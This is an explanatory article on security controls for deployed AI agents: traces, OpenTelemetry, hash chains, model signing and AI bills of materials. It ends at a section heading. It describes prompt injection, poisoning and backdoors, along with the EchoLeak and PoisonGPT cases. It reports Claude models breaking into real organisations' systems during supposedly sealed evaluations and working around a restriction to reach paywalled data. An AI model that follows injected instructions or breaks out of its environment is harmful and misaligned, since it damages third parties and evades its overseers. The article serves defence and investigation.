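# Security controls for deployed AI systems: traceability, explanation, monitoring, red-teaming, shutdown, rollback, recovery and decommissioning

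## What the controls are and what they protect

Organisations use security controls for a deployed AI system to record what the system did, work out why, notice attacks and misbehaviour, stop the system, restore it and eventually retire it. The controls include technical measures, such as a log or a switch that cuts the system off from a payment account, and organisational ones, such as a rule about who may use that switch outside working hours. Most of them come from ordinary computing, where companies have kept audit logs, backups and incident plans for decades.

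An AI system is also software on servers, so the old security measures still apply to it. It adds a model, which is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that turns inputs into outputs. The term "AI system" covers the model and its instructions, data stores, tools, credentials and surrounding software. The definition is this wide because an attacker can target any of these parts, and a fault in another part can look from outside exactly like a fault in the model.

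### A refund agent and its parts

An invented retailer sells kitchen goods online and uses an agent to handle refunds. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps, without a person approving each one. The retailer rents access to the model from a supplier and did not train it. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, uses a similar case, a small shop whose chatbot runs on an outside provider's model and helps customers track orders. The refund agent can also pay out up to £100 without human approval.

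A customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived cracked. The retailer's software joins this message to the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions for the model) and to passages from a retrieval store, a searchable collection of refund policies. It sends the combined text to the model supplier's service. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup, appends the result and sends the longer text back. The model then requests a £40 payment, and the payment tool makes it, using a credential that lets it move the retailer's money. A last call to the model produces the reply to the customer. Handling the complaint takes three model calls and two tool calls, and involves both the retailer and the model supplier.

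| Part | In the refund agent | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The text and examples behind the model | Supplier | Someone plants harmful examples |
| Model weights | The supplier's trained model | Supplier | Theft, tampering, hidden behaviour |
| System prompt | "Refund only within 30 days", and so on | Retailer | One careless edit affects every later decision |
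| Retrieval store | Refund policies | Retailer | A false or outdated policy |
| Tools and credentials | Order lookup, payment tool and its key | Retailer | Permissions wider than the job needs |
| Logs | Messages, model calls, payments | Each company holds some | Gaps, leaks of customer data, deletion by an intruder |
| Supplier's service | The servers that run the model | Supplier | Outage, or a change of model |

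Logs also need protection. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025), a white paper produced with Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, lists monitoring and logging tools among the things attackers can reach. An intruder can falsify the records, steal data from them, or use the tools to reach the model's code.

Three kinds of attack target these parts: prompt injection, poisoning and backdoors. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. For example, the customer's message might contain a fake note from head office telling the agent to refund the whole order twice. (Sotiropoulos uses the term more widely, for any prompt that exploits a weakness in a model to get unintended or harmful output.) Poisoning means planting harmful content in data that a model learns from or retrieves. Many official definitions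 cover only training data, but the retailer is exposed mostly through its policy store, where a forged document can misdirect the agent without anyone touching the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A model might handle refunds correctly for months, then approve any refund if the order note contains a certain odd phrase. Attackers can create a backdoor by poisoning training data or by tampering directly with the weights.

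How long the damage lasts depends on the attack. An injected instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system saves the text and reads it again later. A forged policy keeps working until someone deletes it. A backdoor lasts as long as the retailer uses those weights or any model that inherited the behaviour from them.

### Controls to adapt and controls to build

According to the white paper, existing basic security measures, such as access control, separated networks and checks on suppliers, remain the foundation but are not enough. The paper then gives two lists of what else an organisation needs.

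The first list contains seven capabilities that most large organisations already have but need to adapt for AI. Organisations should add models and their supporting infrastructure to the inventory of equipment and software, map which business processes depend on them, and check that the use of AI complies with existing rules on sensitive data. Secure development should cover models and their data. Incident response plans, and the exercises in which staff rehearse them, should include AI incidents. Recovery tools need rollback procedures for models, and organisations should define criteria for switching the AI off, "if possible".

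The second list contains five capabilities that, according to the paper, organisations must build from scratch: protecting training data against poisoning and accidents, curating prompts to guard against injection, verifying outputs, monitoring systems to detect manipulation in time, and developing guidelines and tools for red-teaming, which is authorised testing where people or programs attack a system to find its failures. The paper notes that humans mostly did the output verification. If a refund agent handles thousands of requests a week, having humans check every output would remove much of the reason for using it.

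The lists are based on workshops and interviews with security and AI specialists, without measurements of how well any control works. They are best read as informed opinion from January 2025 about where the gaps were. The sorting is also debatable. Rollback is listed among the controls to adapt, which is fair for a company that trains and stores its own models. But the retailer's model runs on someone else's servers, so the retailer may have no existing procedure to adapt.

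The white paper's treatment of explainability and traceability has held up better. Security specialists traditionally protect three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The white paper adds explainability and traceability because an organisation without them may be unable to investigate a compromise or limit the harm. If the refund agent makes forty wrong payments on a Monday, the cause could be a forged policy, a batch of injected messages or a new version of the supplier's model, and each needs a different repair. The retailer won't know which repair to make if it cannot trace which text went into those forty decisions.

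Their definition of explainability is too loose for an investigation, though. A model counts as explainable if human users can comprehend its outputs, but a user can comprehend "refund approved" without knowing what led the model to write it. An investigation needs an account of which inputs or internal processes produced the output.

### The control catalogues

Several bodies have since written catalogues detailed enough for an auditor to work through. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from design to end of life, and states who is responsible for each duty. ETSI, a European standards organisation, reused the text with few changes in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). This became a European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026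 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. The UK government promised on the Code's landing page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), to update the Code to match the standard, but had listed no update by May 2026.

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators are required to log system and user actions, and developers to keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. Both must write and test a recovery plan. The standard recommends, but does not require, the ability to restore a known good state and a log of changes to the system prompt. No provision expressly covers switching a system off.

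The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has gone further towards a standard that companies can certify against. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with 13 of the objectives in a domain for the security of the model itself. The accompanying guidance divides the work by role, so model providers, application providers and customers can each find their part. Companies can submit a self-assessment or pay for an outside audit. Bregkou, who works for the Alliance, also reports that 85 of the 247 objectives have no counterpart in the EU AI Act, largely because the Act does not prescribe infrastructure security. Whether the controls work when needed is a separate question. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the Alliance's plan for extending the matrix, schedules the development of protocols for testing rollback and containment for October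 to December 2026, with pilot assessments not until 2027.

OWASP, a security community best known for its lists of web vulnerabilities, maintains the AI Exchange, an online guide to threats and controls. The guide's *General controls* chapter is more useful to engineers than to auditors because it lists the assets specific to AI, notes where ISO standards fall short on each control, and advises teams to extend their existing software practices to AI engineers instead of leaving them to work separately.

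In the United States, the equivalent work is much less advanced. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing "overlays" for SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, then modifies and supplements them for one type of system. NIST plans five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated in October 2026. It listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, so a company that runs an agent has no NIST overlay to follow.

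NIST renamed its overlays from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October but left earlier documents as they were, so anyone looking for the overlays has to search under both names. The change follows an executive order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still used "AI".

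### Four differences from ordinary software

The UK government justified a separate code by citing data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, "model obfuscation" and differences in how organisations manage data. Most of these problems stem from four properties of AI systems that weaken controls which work well in other systems.

**Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights.** In an ordinary refund program, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the purchase date with a 30-day limit. Training a model instead adjusts its weights, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. The rule, if the model has learned one, is spread across numbers that mean nothing individually. OWASP describes machine learning as inductive, whereas ordinary software is deductive, so that being wrong some of the time is part of how machine learning works.

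This weakens a standard control, ETSI's requirement that developers publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they hand to others. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches, the retailer knows it has the same weights the supplier released, but the hash will also match if the backdoor was there before release. ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it wants them to record where public training data came from.

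**The same input can give different outputs.** A language model does not compute a single answer. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) it computes a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. When $T$ is near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Outputs can still vary, because computers round their arithmetic and the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the other customers' requests the server is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and all the text after it may then differ.

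This makes testing harder. Suppose the agent wrongly pays out on one run in a thousand for some type of request. A hundred test runs will show no failure with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The retailer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and at 20,000 such requests a week it would meanwhile make around 20 wrong payments weekly. These figures assume that runs are independent and customers are honest. A dishonest customer can repeat a request until the agent wrongly pays. If an investigator replays a suspicious request and gets a correct answer, the original answer may still have been wrong.

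**Data can act as instructions.** A language model receives the system prompt, the retrieved policy and the customer's complaint as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which part is which, and training can teach the model to give the system prompt priority, but the same learned process handles all the text and determines which instructions the model follows. This separation is less firm than the one that protects databases from an older attack, in which a user types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text.

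So the retailer has to treat every document the agent can open as a possible source of commands, including emails, order notes and web pages that strangers wrote. It also has reason to set hard limits outside the model. If the payment tool's code rejects any refund above the price of the order, no wording in a customer's message can produce a larger one. ETSI's requirement that an AI system get only the permissions its function needs follows the same logic. It is one of the ordinary security practices that apply to AI systems unchanged.

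**The system's state is spread over several components and suppliers.** The refund agent's behavior depends on the model version, the system prompt, the policy store, the tools' permissions and its saved conversations. Different people change these at different times. If the model, prompt, store and permissions have each gone through three versions, 81 combinations are possible, and the retailer has probably tested only a handful. Restoring last week's system prompt would not remove a forged policy that entered the store the week before.

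OWASP advises versioning code, configuration, training data and models as a combination, so that engineers can trace a fault and roll back to a set that worked together. A company that owns all of those parts can do this with some discipline, but the retailer cannot store a copy of its supplier's weights and may not learn exactly when they changed. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer keep calling a particular version of a model. Because ETSI does not require this, the retailer has to get these commitments into its contract in advance.

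## Recording what an AI system did

To find out why its agent made one of those forty wrong payments, the retailer needs a trace, which is a linked record of one task's inputs, model calls, tool calls and results. An ordinary server log, with one line per request, would show that the software contacted the model supplier three times and the payment company once, but not the text in the model's input when it requested the payment.

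A usable trace records the time of each step, the identities of the customer and the agent, the versions of the model and the system prompt, and sampling settings such as the temperature. It includes the documents the software retrieved, any human approval, and each tool call with its arguments (the values the model supplied) and its result. Every step in a task carries the same identifier, so an investigator can find that task among the thousands that ran that day.

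### The OpenTelemetry format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a list of named fields. All spans in a task share a trace ID, and each holds the ID of the span that started it, so a viewing tool can draw the task as a tree.

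OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for recording model calls, retrievals and tool calls. The record of a model call, known as a span, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. In the document's example values, "gpt-4-0613" responds to a request for "gpt-4", so a customer who logs only the requested model can miss a change of version. Other fields hold the temperature, random seed, conversation ID, and the name, arguments and result of each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's ID, name and version.

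OpenTelemetry's defaults leave out content that incident investigators are likely to need. Instructions, prompts, outputs, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results are all "opt-in", which means that instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) should not capture them unless the developer turns this on. This default is reasonable because such content is large and often sensitive. But a default trace of a refund would show that the payment tool ran at 09:14 without showing how much it paid.

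For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. The document doesn't yet define a common format for those references and has a "TODO" in its place. It also lists no field on model or tool spans for an approval, the customer's identity or the system prompt version, so the retailer has to add its own.

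The conventions are still changing. A summary by the software vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentation to keep producing the old version by default, so two libraries in one system may use different names for the same thing, and a saved search for one name will miss records that use the other. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

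Adopting the format also takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that covering each new framework takes "substantial engineering time", and that the project's engineers have been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it. Suppliers have started to help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a public beta of OpenTelemetry export from its platform in October (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Such an export can cover the supplier's side of a refund, but the retailer must record the activity of its policy store and payment tool itself, because they run on its own servers.

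### Reconstructing one wrong refund

Here is an invented trace of one of the forty payments, from a retailer that has switched on content recording and added the missing fields.

| Time | Step | What the trace holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:14:02 | Task starts | Trace ID 5f2c; customer C-8841; refund agent, version 3.2; message about a cracked kettle |
| 09:14:02 | Retrieval | Document "returns-kitchen", revision 7, with its text |
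| 09:14:03 | Model call 1 | Model version; system prompt version 14; temperature 0.2; full input; output asks for an order lookup |
| 09:14:05 | Order lookup | Argument: order 30117. Result: kettle, £40, delivered 52 days ago |
| 09:14:06 | Model call 2 | Same versions and settings; output asks for a £40 payment |
| 09:14:08 | Payment | Arguments: order 30117, £40. Result: paid. Approval: none required under £100 |
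| 09:14:09 | Model call 3 | Reply telling the customer that the money is on its way |

The investigator works backwards from the payment. The tool paid what the model requested, so the tool is not at fault. The order lookup returned the right delivery date, and the customer's message contains nothing that looks like an instruction to the agent. Version 14 of the system prompt still limits refunds to 30 days. But revision 7 of the returns policy allows 90 days for kitchen goods, and the policy store's history shows that a contractor's account uploaded it on Sunday night. The investigator searches Monday's traces for revision 7 and finds all forty wrong payments.

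That is strong circumstantial evidence. To confirm it, the retailer could run the same input many times with revision 6 in place of revision 7 and compare how often the agent pays. A single rerun would prove little, since the same input can give different outputs.

Remove any one field and part of this reasoning fails.

| Field removed | Question the retailer can no longer answer |
| --- | --- |
| Trace ID | Which model call led to this payment, when the agent was serving several customers at 09:14? |
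| Time | Did the payment come before or after Sunday's upload? |
| Customer identity | Did one person collect several of the forty refunds? |
| Agent identity | Did this agent make the payment, or another program that uses the same payment key? |
| Model version | Did the supplier change the model over the weekend? |
| Prompt version | Was the 30-day limit still in force? |
| Sampling settings | Under what settings should the retailer rerun the request? |
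| Retrieved document | Where did the 90 days come from? |
| Tool arguments | Did the model ask for £40, or did the payment tool get the amount wrong? |
| Tool results | Did the lookup return the right date, and did the money leave the account? |
| Approval | Did an employee wave the payment through, or did the rules not call for one? |

OpenTelemetry's minimum for a retrieved document is an ID and a relevance score. If someone restores the old policy on Tuesday, an investigator who looks up the ID "returns-kitchen" will find a harmless text. The trace therefore has to include either the document's text or its revision number, and the revision number is only enough if the store keeps old revisions.

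### Making tampering visible

The contractor's account may belong to an intruder, and an intruder who can upload a policy may also be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses the fingerprints from the previous section, which a hash function $H$ can compute from a log entry as easily as from a file. Take three log entries: $e_1$ (the order lookup), $e_2$ (the £40 payment) and $e_3$ (the reply). The software computes

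$$h_1 = H(e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3)$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Suppose the intruder changes £40 to £4 in $e_2$. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets a different $h_2$, which no longer matches the stored one. If the intruder replaces $h_2$ as well, $h_3$ stops matching.

An intruder with full control of the log can recompute the chain from $e_2$ onwards, or cut entries off the end and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. So the retailer has to send the latest hash at regular intervals to a place the intruder cannot write to, such as its auditor's server. The auditor can then detect any rewriting of the three entries by checking them against its copy of $h_3$. If the retailer sends the hash hourly, the intruder can still alter whatever the software has logged since the last hash was sent.

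Chains work poorly when an outsider needs to check one old entry. To show that the first of a million entries is part of the chain, the retailer must hand over all the later entries, which contain other customers' complaints, and the outsider must recompute a million hashes.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. With four entries $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

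$$\text{root} = H\big(H(H(a)\,\|\,H(b))\;\|\;H(H(c)\,\|\,H(d))\big)$$

To prove that $c$ is in the log, the retailer supplies $c$ and two hashes, $H(d)$ and the combined hash of $a$ and $b$. The auditor hashes $c$, joins the result with $H(d)$ and hashes again, then joins that with the combined hash of $a$ and $b$ and hashes a third time. The auditor then compares the final hash with the root already on file. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the common hash length of 32 bytes.

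Neither structure can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a bug makes the software write "approved by a supervisor" on every payment, the chain will preserve the false entries. If someone steals the payment key and uses it from another computer, the chain will have no gap, because no entry was written. The best check for unrecorded events is a record that somebody else keeps. If the payment company's statement shows 41 refunds and the log shows 40, the retailer knows that one refund bypassed the agent.

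### What investigators need

A regulator, a supplier or an outside investigator will have other questions besides the retailer's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to match records to causes. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single cause, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

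System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a planted instruction. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did with its inputs. It may have overlooked something, misread its significance, chosen badly or carried out a good choice incorrectly. These labels describe behaviour and do not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

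In the refund case, the false policy is a contextual factor. The lack of any check on who may upload policies looks to me like a system factor, though the paper acknowledges that the two can be hard to tell apart. The agent's choice to follow the 90-day policy over the 30-day rule in its prompt is a cognitive error. Each of these has a different defence, and any one of those defences would have stopped the payment.

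Ezell and colleagues then set out which records can reveal which cause.

| Records | What they include | Causes they help to identify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside content, the model's written reasoning, actions, timestamps; inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | All three groups |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, exact versions and settings, access to the system for reruns | Mainly system factors; settings and access help with all three |
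| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after use | Contextual factors |

Investigators need a dated log of changes to an AI system to work out which changes, alone or in combination, may have caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The company had changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and it concluded that the combination may have caused the problem. A month later, a single edit to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

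Under the proposal, an incident report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and basic facts about the tools. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component and show them to investigators on request.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From the public advisories, they could not determine whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences. Their framework is still a proposal. EchoLeak is stronger evidence that investigators lack these records than that having them would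 lead investigators to the right cause.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Stored records let developers look for past incidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises that were meant to be sealed.

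Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and the earliest of the six dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Without the transcripts, these break-ins might well have stayed unknown, but the transcripts had been available for months. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

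Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in it, which dated from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These included transcripts from its red team, non-cyber evaluations, training environments, subagent logs "and more", and the company does not describe any of them as production use. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others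 as severe.

How reassuring this is depends on how reliable the first scan was, because nobody reviewed the 98% that it passed over. Finding the four known incidents again is a reasonable but weak check, because the scan's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. The search also covered only one kind of event. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases that the company considered much less severe, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee.

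The transcripts were least useful for explaining why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, on the grounds that Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided that the model's own statements did not justify such strong claims. Its staff had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with the evidence edited. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real did little to change its behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. The staff also looked in the model's training for a root cause of its biased reasoning and did not find a single one.

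Those reruns needed both the full transcript and the model that produced it. The retailer can store the transcript, but it can repeat the experiment only while its supplier still offers that version of the model.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that refunds kettles would not normally count as high-risk. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once in use.

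Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Because each must keep only the logs it controls, a deployer whose contract leaves all the logs with the provider may have none to examine.

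These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers, such as lifts.

The Act is much vaguer than OpenTelemetry about what a log should contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A company could comply with Article 12 without recording which version of its system prompt was running.

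### The case against keeping everything

Full logs are a security risk. At 20,000 requests a week, six months of traces would hold about half a million customer messages, with names, addresses and anything else people put in their complaints. An intruder who reached the logs would get all of this, so logging, which is meant to limit the harm from an attack, could greatly increase it. The usual safeguards are to redact the logs, restrict who can read them, and delete them soon.

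Redaction works well for data that no investigator needs. The software can drop card numbers and replace each customer's name with a constant code, so staff can still see that one person asked for nine refunds. Redaction works badly on free text, because the text may be the evidence. A filter that removes anything odd from a complaint could also remove the injected instruction. Ezell and colleagues propose redacting the reports that companies share and keeping complete records internally, which helps with disclosure but still leaves companies holding a large store of unredacted data.

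Access limits protect against curious or careless staff, and against an intruder who has taken over an ordinary account. OpenTelemetry's advice to keep content apart from the spans helps limit access, since an engineer investigating a slow response needs the timings but not the complaints. Separate storage also makes it possible to delete messages without deleting entries from a hash chain, which would break it. If the chain contains only a hash of each message, the retailer can erase the message and the chain will still verify. The software should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the message, because otherwise someone could recover a short text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility. These measures do little against an intruder who gets into the content store itself.

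Of the three, only short retention reduces the amount of data stored, but Anthropic's search shows that it can also delete records before anyone knows they are needed. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the runs from April before anyone looked for them. Even six months, the EU's minimum, would have been too short for the January incident, which was discovered in August. Keeping those transcripts did little harm to anyone's privacy because they came from tests, but a retailer that keeps complaints for as long puts its customers' data at risk.

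I think the objection succeeds against recording everything about everyone, and a chatbot that only gives out opening hours probably needs no stored conversations. The objection is much weaker for an agent that moves money. For such an agent, the retailer can keep versions, times, document revisions and payment amounts for a long period at modest risk, and keep the messages separately for some months. Ezell and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with a default period for keeping complete logs, a longer period where an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions, and an extension when an incident needs more investigation.

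The retailer also has to find out which records its supplier keeps. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A retailer with such an agreement may hold the only copy of its agent's inputs and outputs.

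## Tracing models and outputs to their origin

The trace of the forty wrong refunds includes a model version, but the retailer's only evidence for that version is its supplier's statement. The trace also does not record where the model came from or what data shaped it. These are questions of provenance, the documented origin and history of a model, dataset or output. An organisation can look for evidence of provenance in the model file, a list of the system's components, the training data and the output itself.

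### Signing the model file

A company that downloads a model needs to know that the files came from the real publisher and nobody altered them on the way. A hash published beside the download is weak evidence, because an intruder who can replace the files can often replace the hash too. A digital signature is harder to fake because producing it requires the publisher's private key, though anyone with the matching public key can check it.

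The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) defined a common format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the bundle, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
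3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

Signing the whole bundle matters because a tampered tokenizer or configuration file can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay identical.

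The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, or a valid signature from anyone would pass. IBM tells people who download its Granite models to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a publisher name one letter away from the real one. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, since a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it. That may be optimistic, because the signature could identify only an email address that the attacker created for the attack.

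Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a public hub, when a team selects it for an application, and when developers train it further. Large publishers have begun signing their models. NVIDIA, for example, signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A valid signature shows who published the weights and that they haven't changed since, but like a matching hash, it isn't evidence that the weights are safe. Google's earlier post suggested pairing signatures with SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built, to tie the model file to a particular training process.

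The retailer cannot do any of this because it never receives the files. It can only ask its supplier to verify the model on the supplier's servers and to commit to doing so in the contract.

### Listing the components

Many software companies give customers a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When a component turns out to have a flaw, customers can search the list to find out within minutes whether they are affected. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for both.

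The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' national cybersecurity agencies, has published "minimum elements" for such a list. These voluntary elements cover the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets and infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 elements and object that they cannot serve as a minimum if nobody has to meet them. They also find some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

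For the refund agent, the quality of the list would depend heavily on whether the retailer ran an open model itself or rented a closed one.

| Field | Open model on the retailer's servers | Supplier's closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model name and version | Taken from the download page | Whatever the supplier reports |
| Hash of the weights | Retailer computes it | Unknown, since the retailer has no file |
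| Earlier models it derives from | Publisher may list them | Usually undisclosed |
| Training datasets | Publisher may list them | Usually a trade secret |
| Policy store | Name, revision and hash | Name, revision and hash |

Friedman and Leiserson report that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They want companies to keep the fields anyway and mark them as "known unknowns". The G7 document has a similar rule for hashes, under which an author without access to the file should enter "unknown". A risk manager can then see that somebody asked for the information, whereas a blank field could mean that nobody did.

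Open models are better documented, but their documentation still has large gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used OWASP's generator to produce lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Every list got full marks for its required fields, worth 20 points, but these include items such as the list's own serial number. The fields that would help an investigator were much less complete. About 73% of the lists gave a licence and 39% named any dataset, while the documentation of limits, risks and evaluation was on average only about 20% complete. The score measures whether a field has content, so a false entry counts as much as a true one.

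The generator can only collect what publishers wrote down. An alternative is to produce the record during training, when the software can still log which files it reads. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that does this, on the grounds that a model's origins are rarely visible from the model itself. According to Erfan and colleagues, its signed lists include hashes and details of the training environment. The tool helps only with models whose developers choose to use it.

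A retailer that cannot get a full list can still ask narrower questions. Friedman and Leiserson suggest contracts under which the supplier tracks its components privately and answers specific queries, such as whether it used a dataset later found to be poisoned. The retailer would have to trust the answer or pay a third party to check it. Even a perfect list would have missed the forged returns policy unless the retailer regenerated the list after every upload, because a bill of materials describes what went into a system and gives little information about its state on a given day.

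### From an output back to the training data

To answer that query about a poisoned dataset, the supplier needs lineage, which is a record of each dataset's sources and what was done to the data. Suppose its engineers merged three public collections of customer-service dialogues, removed duplicates and translated the rest. If someone later finds planted examples in one collection, the lineage shows which merged datasets contain it and which models were trained on them. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, proposed extending OpenSSF's signed manifests to datasets so that companies could run this search.

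Engineers have to record lineage as they go. Hashes identify only exact copies, so removing a single duplicate from a merged dataset gives it a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Friedman and Leiserson add that a company may not know what others did to the data before it arrived, and that very large or constantly changing datasets are hard to hash.

Lineage narrows the search to datasets, while attribution is meant to trace one output to the individual documents behind it. The two main approaches to attribution are used to answer different questions.

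#### Matching the text

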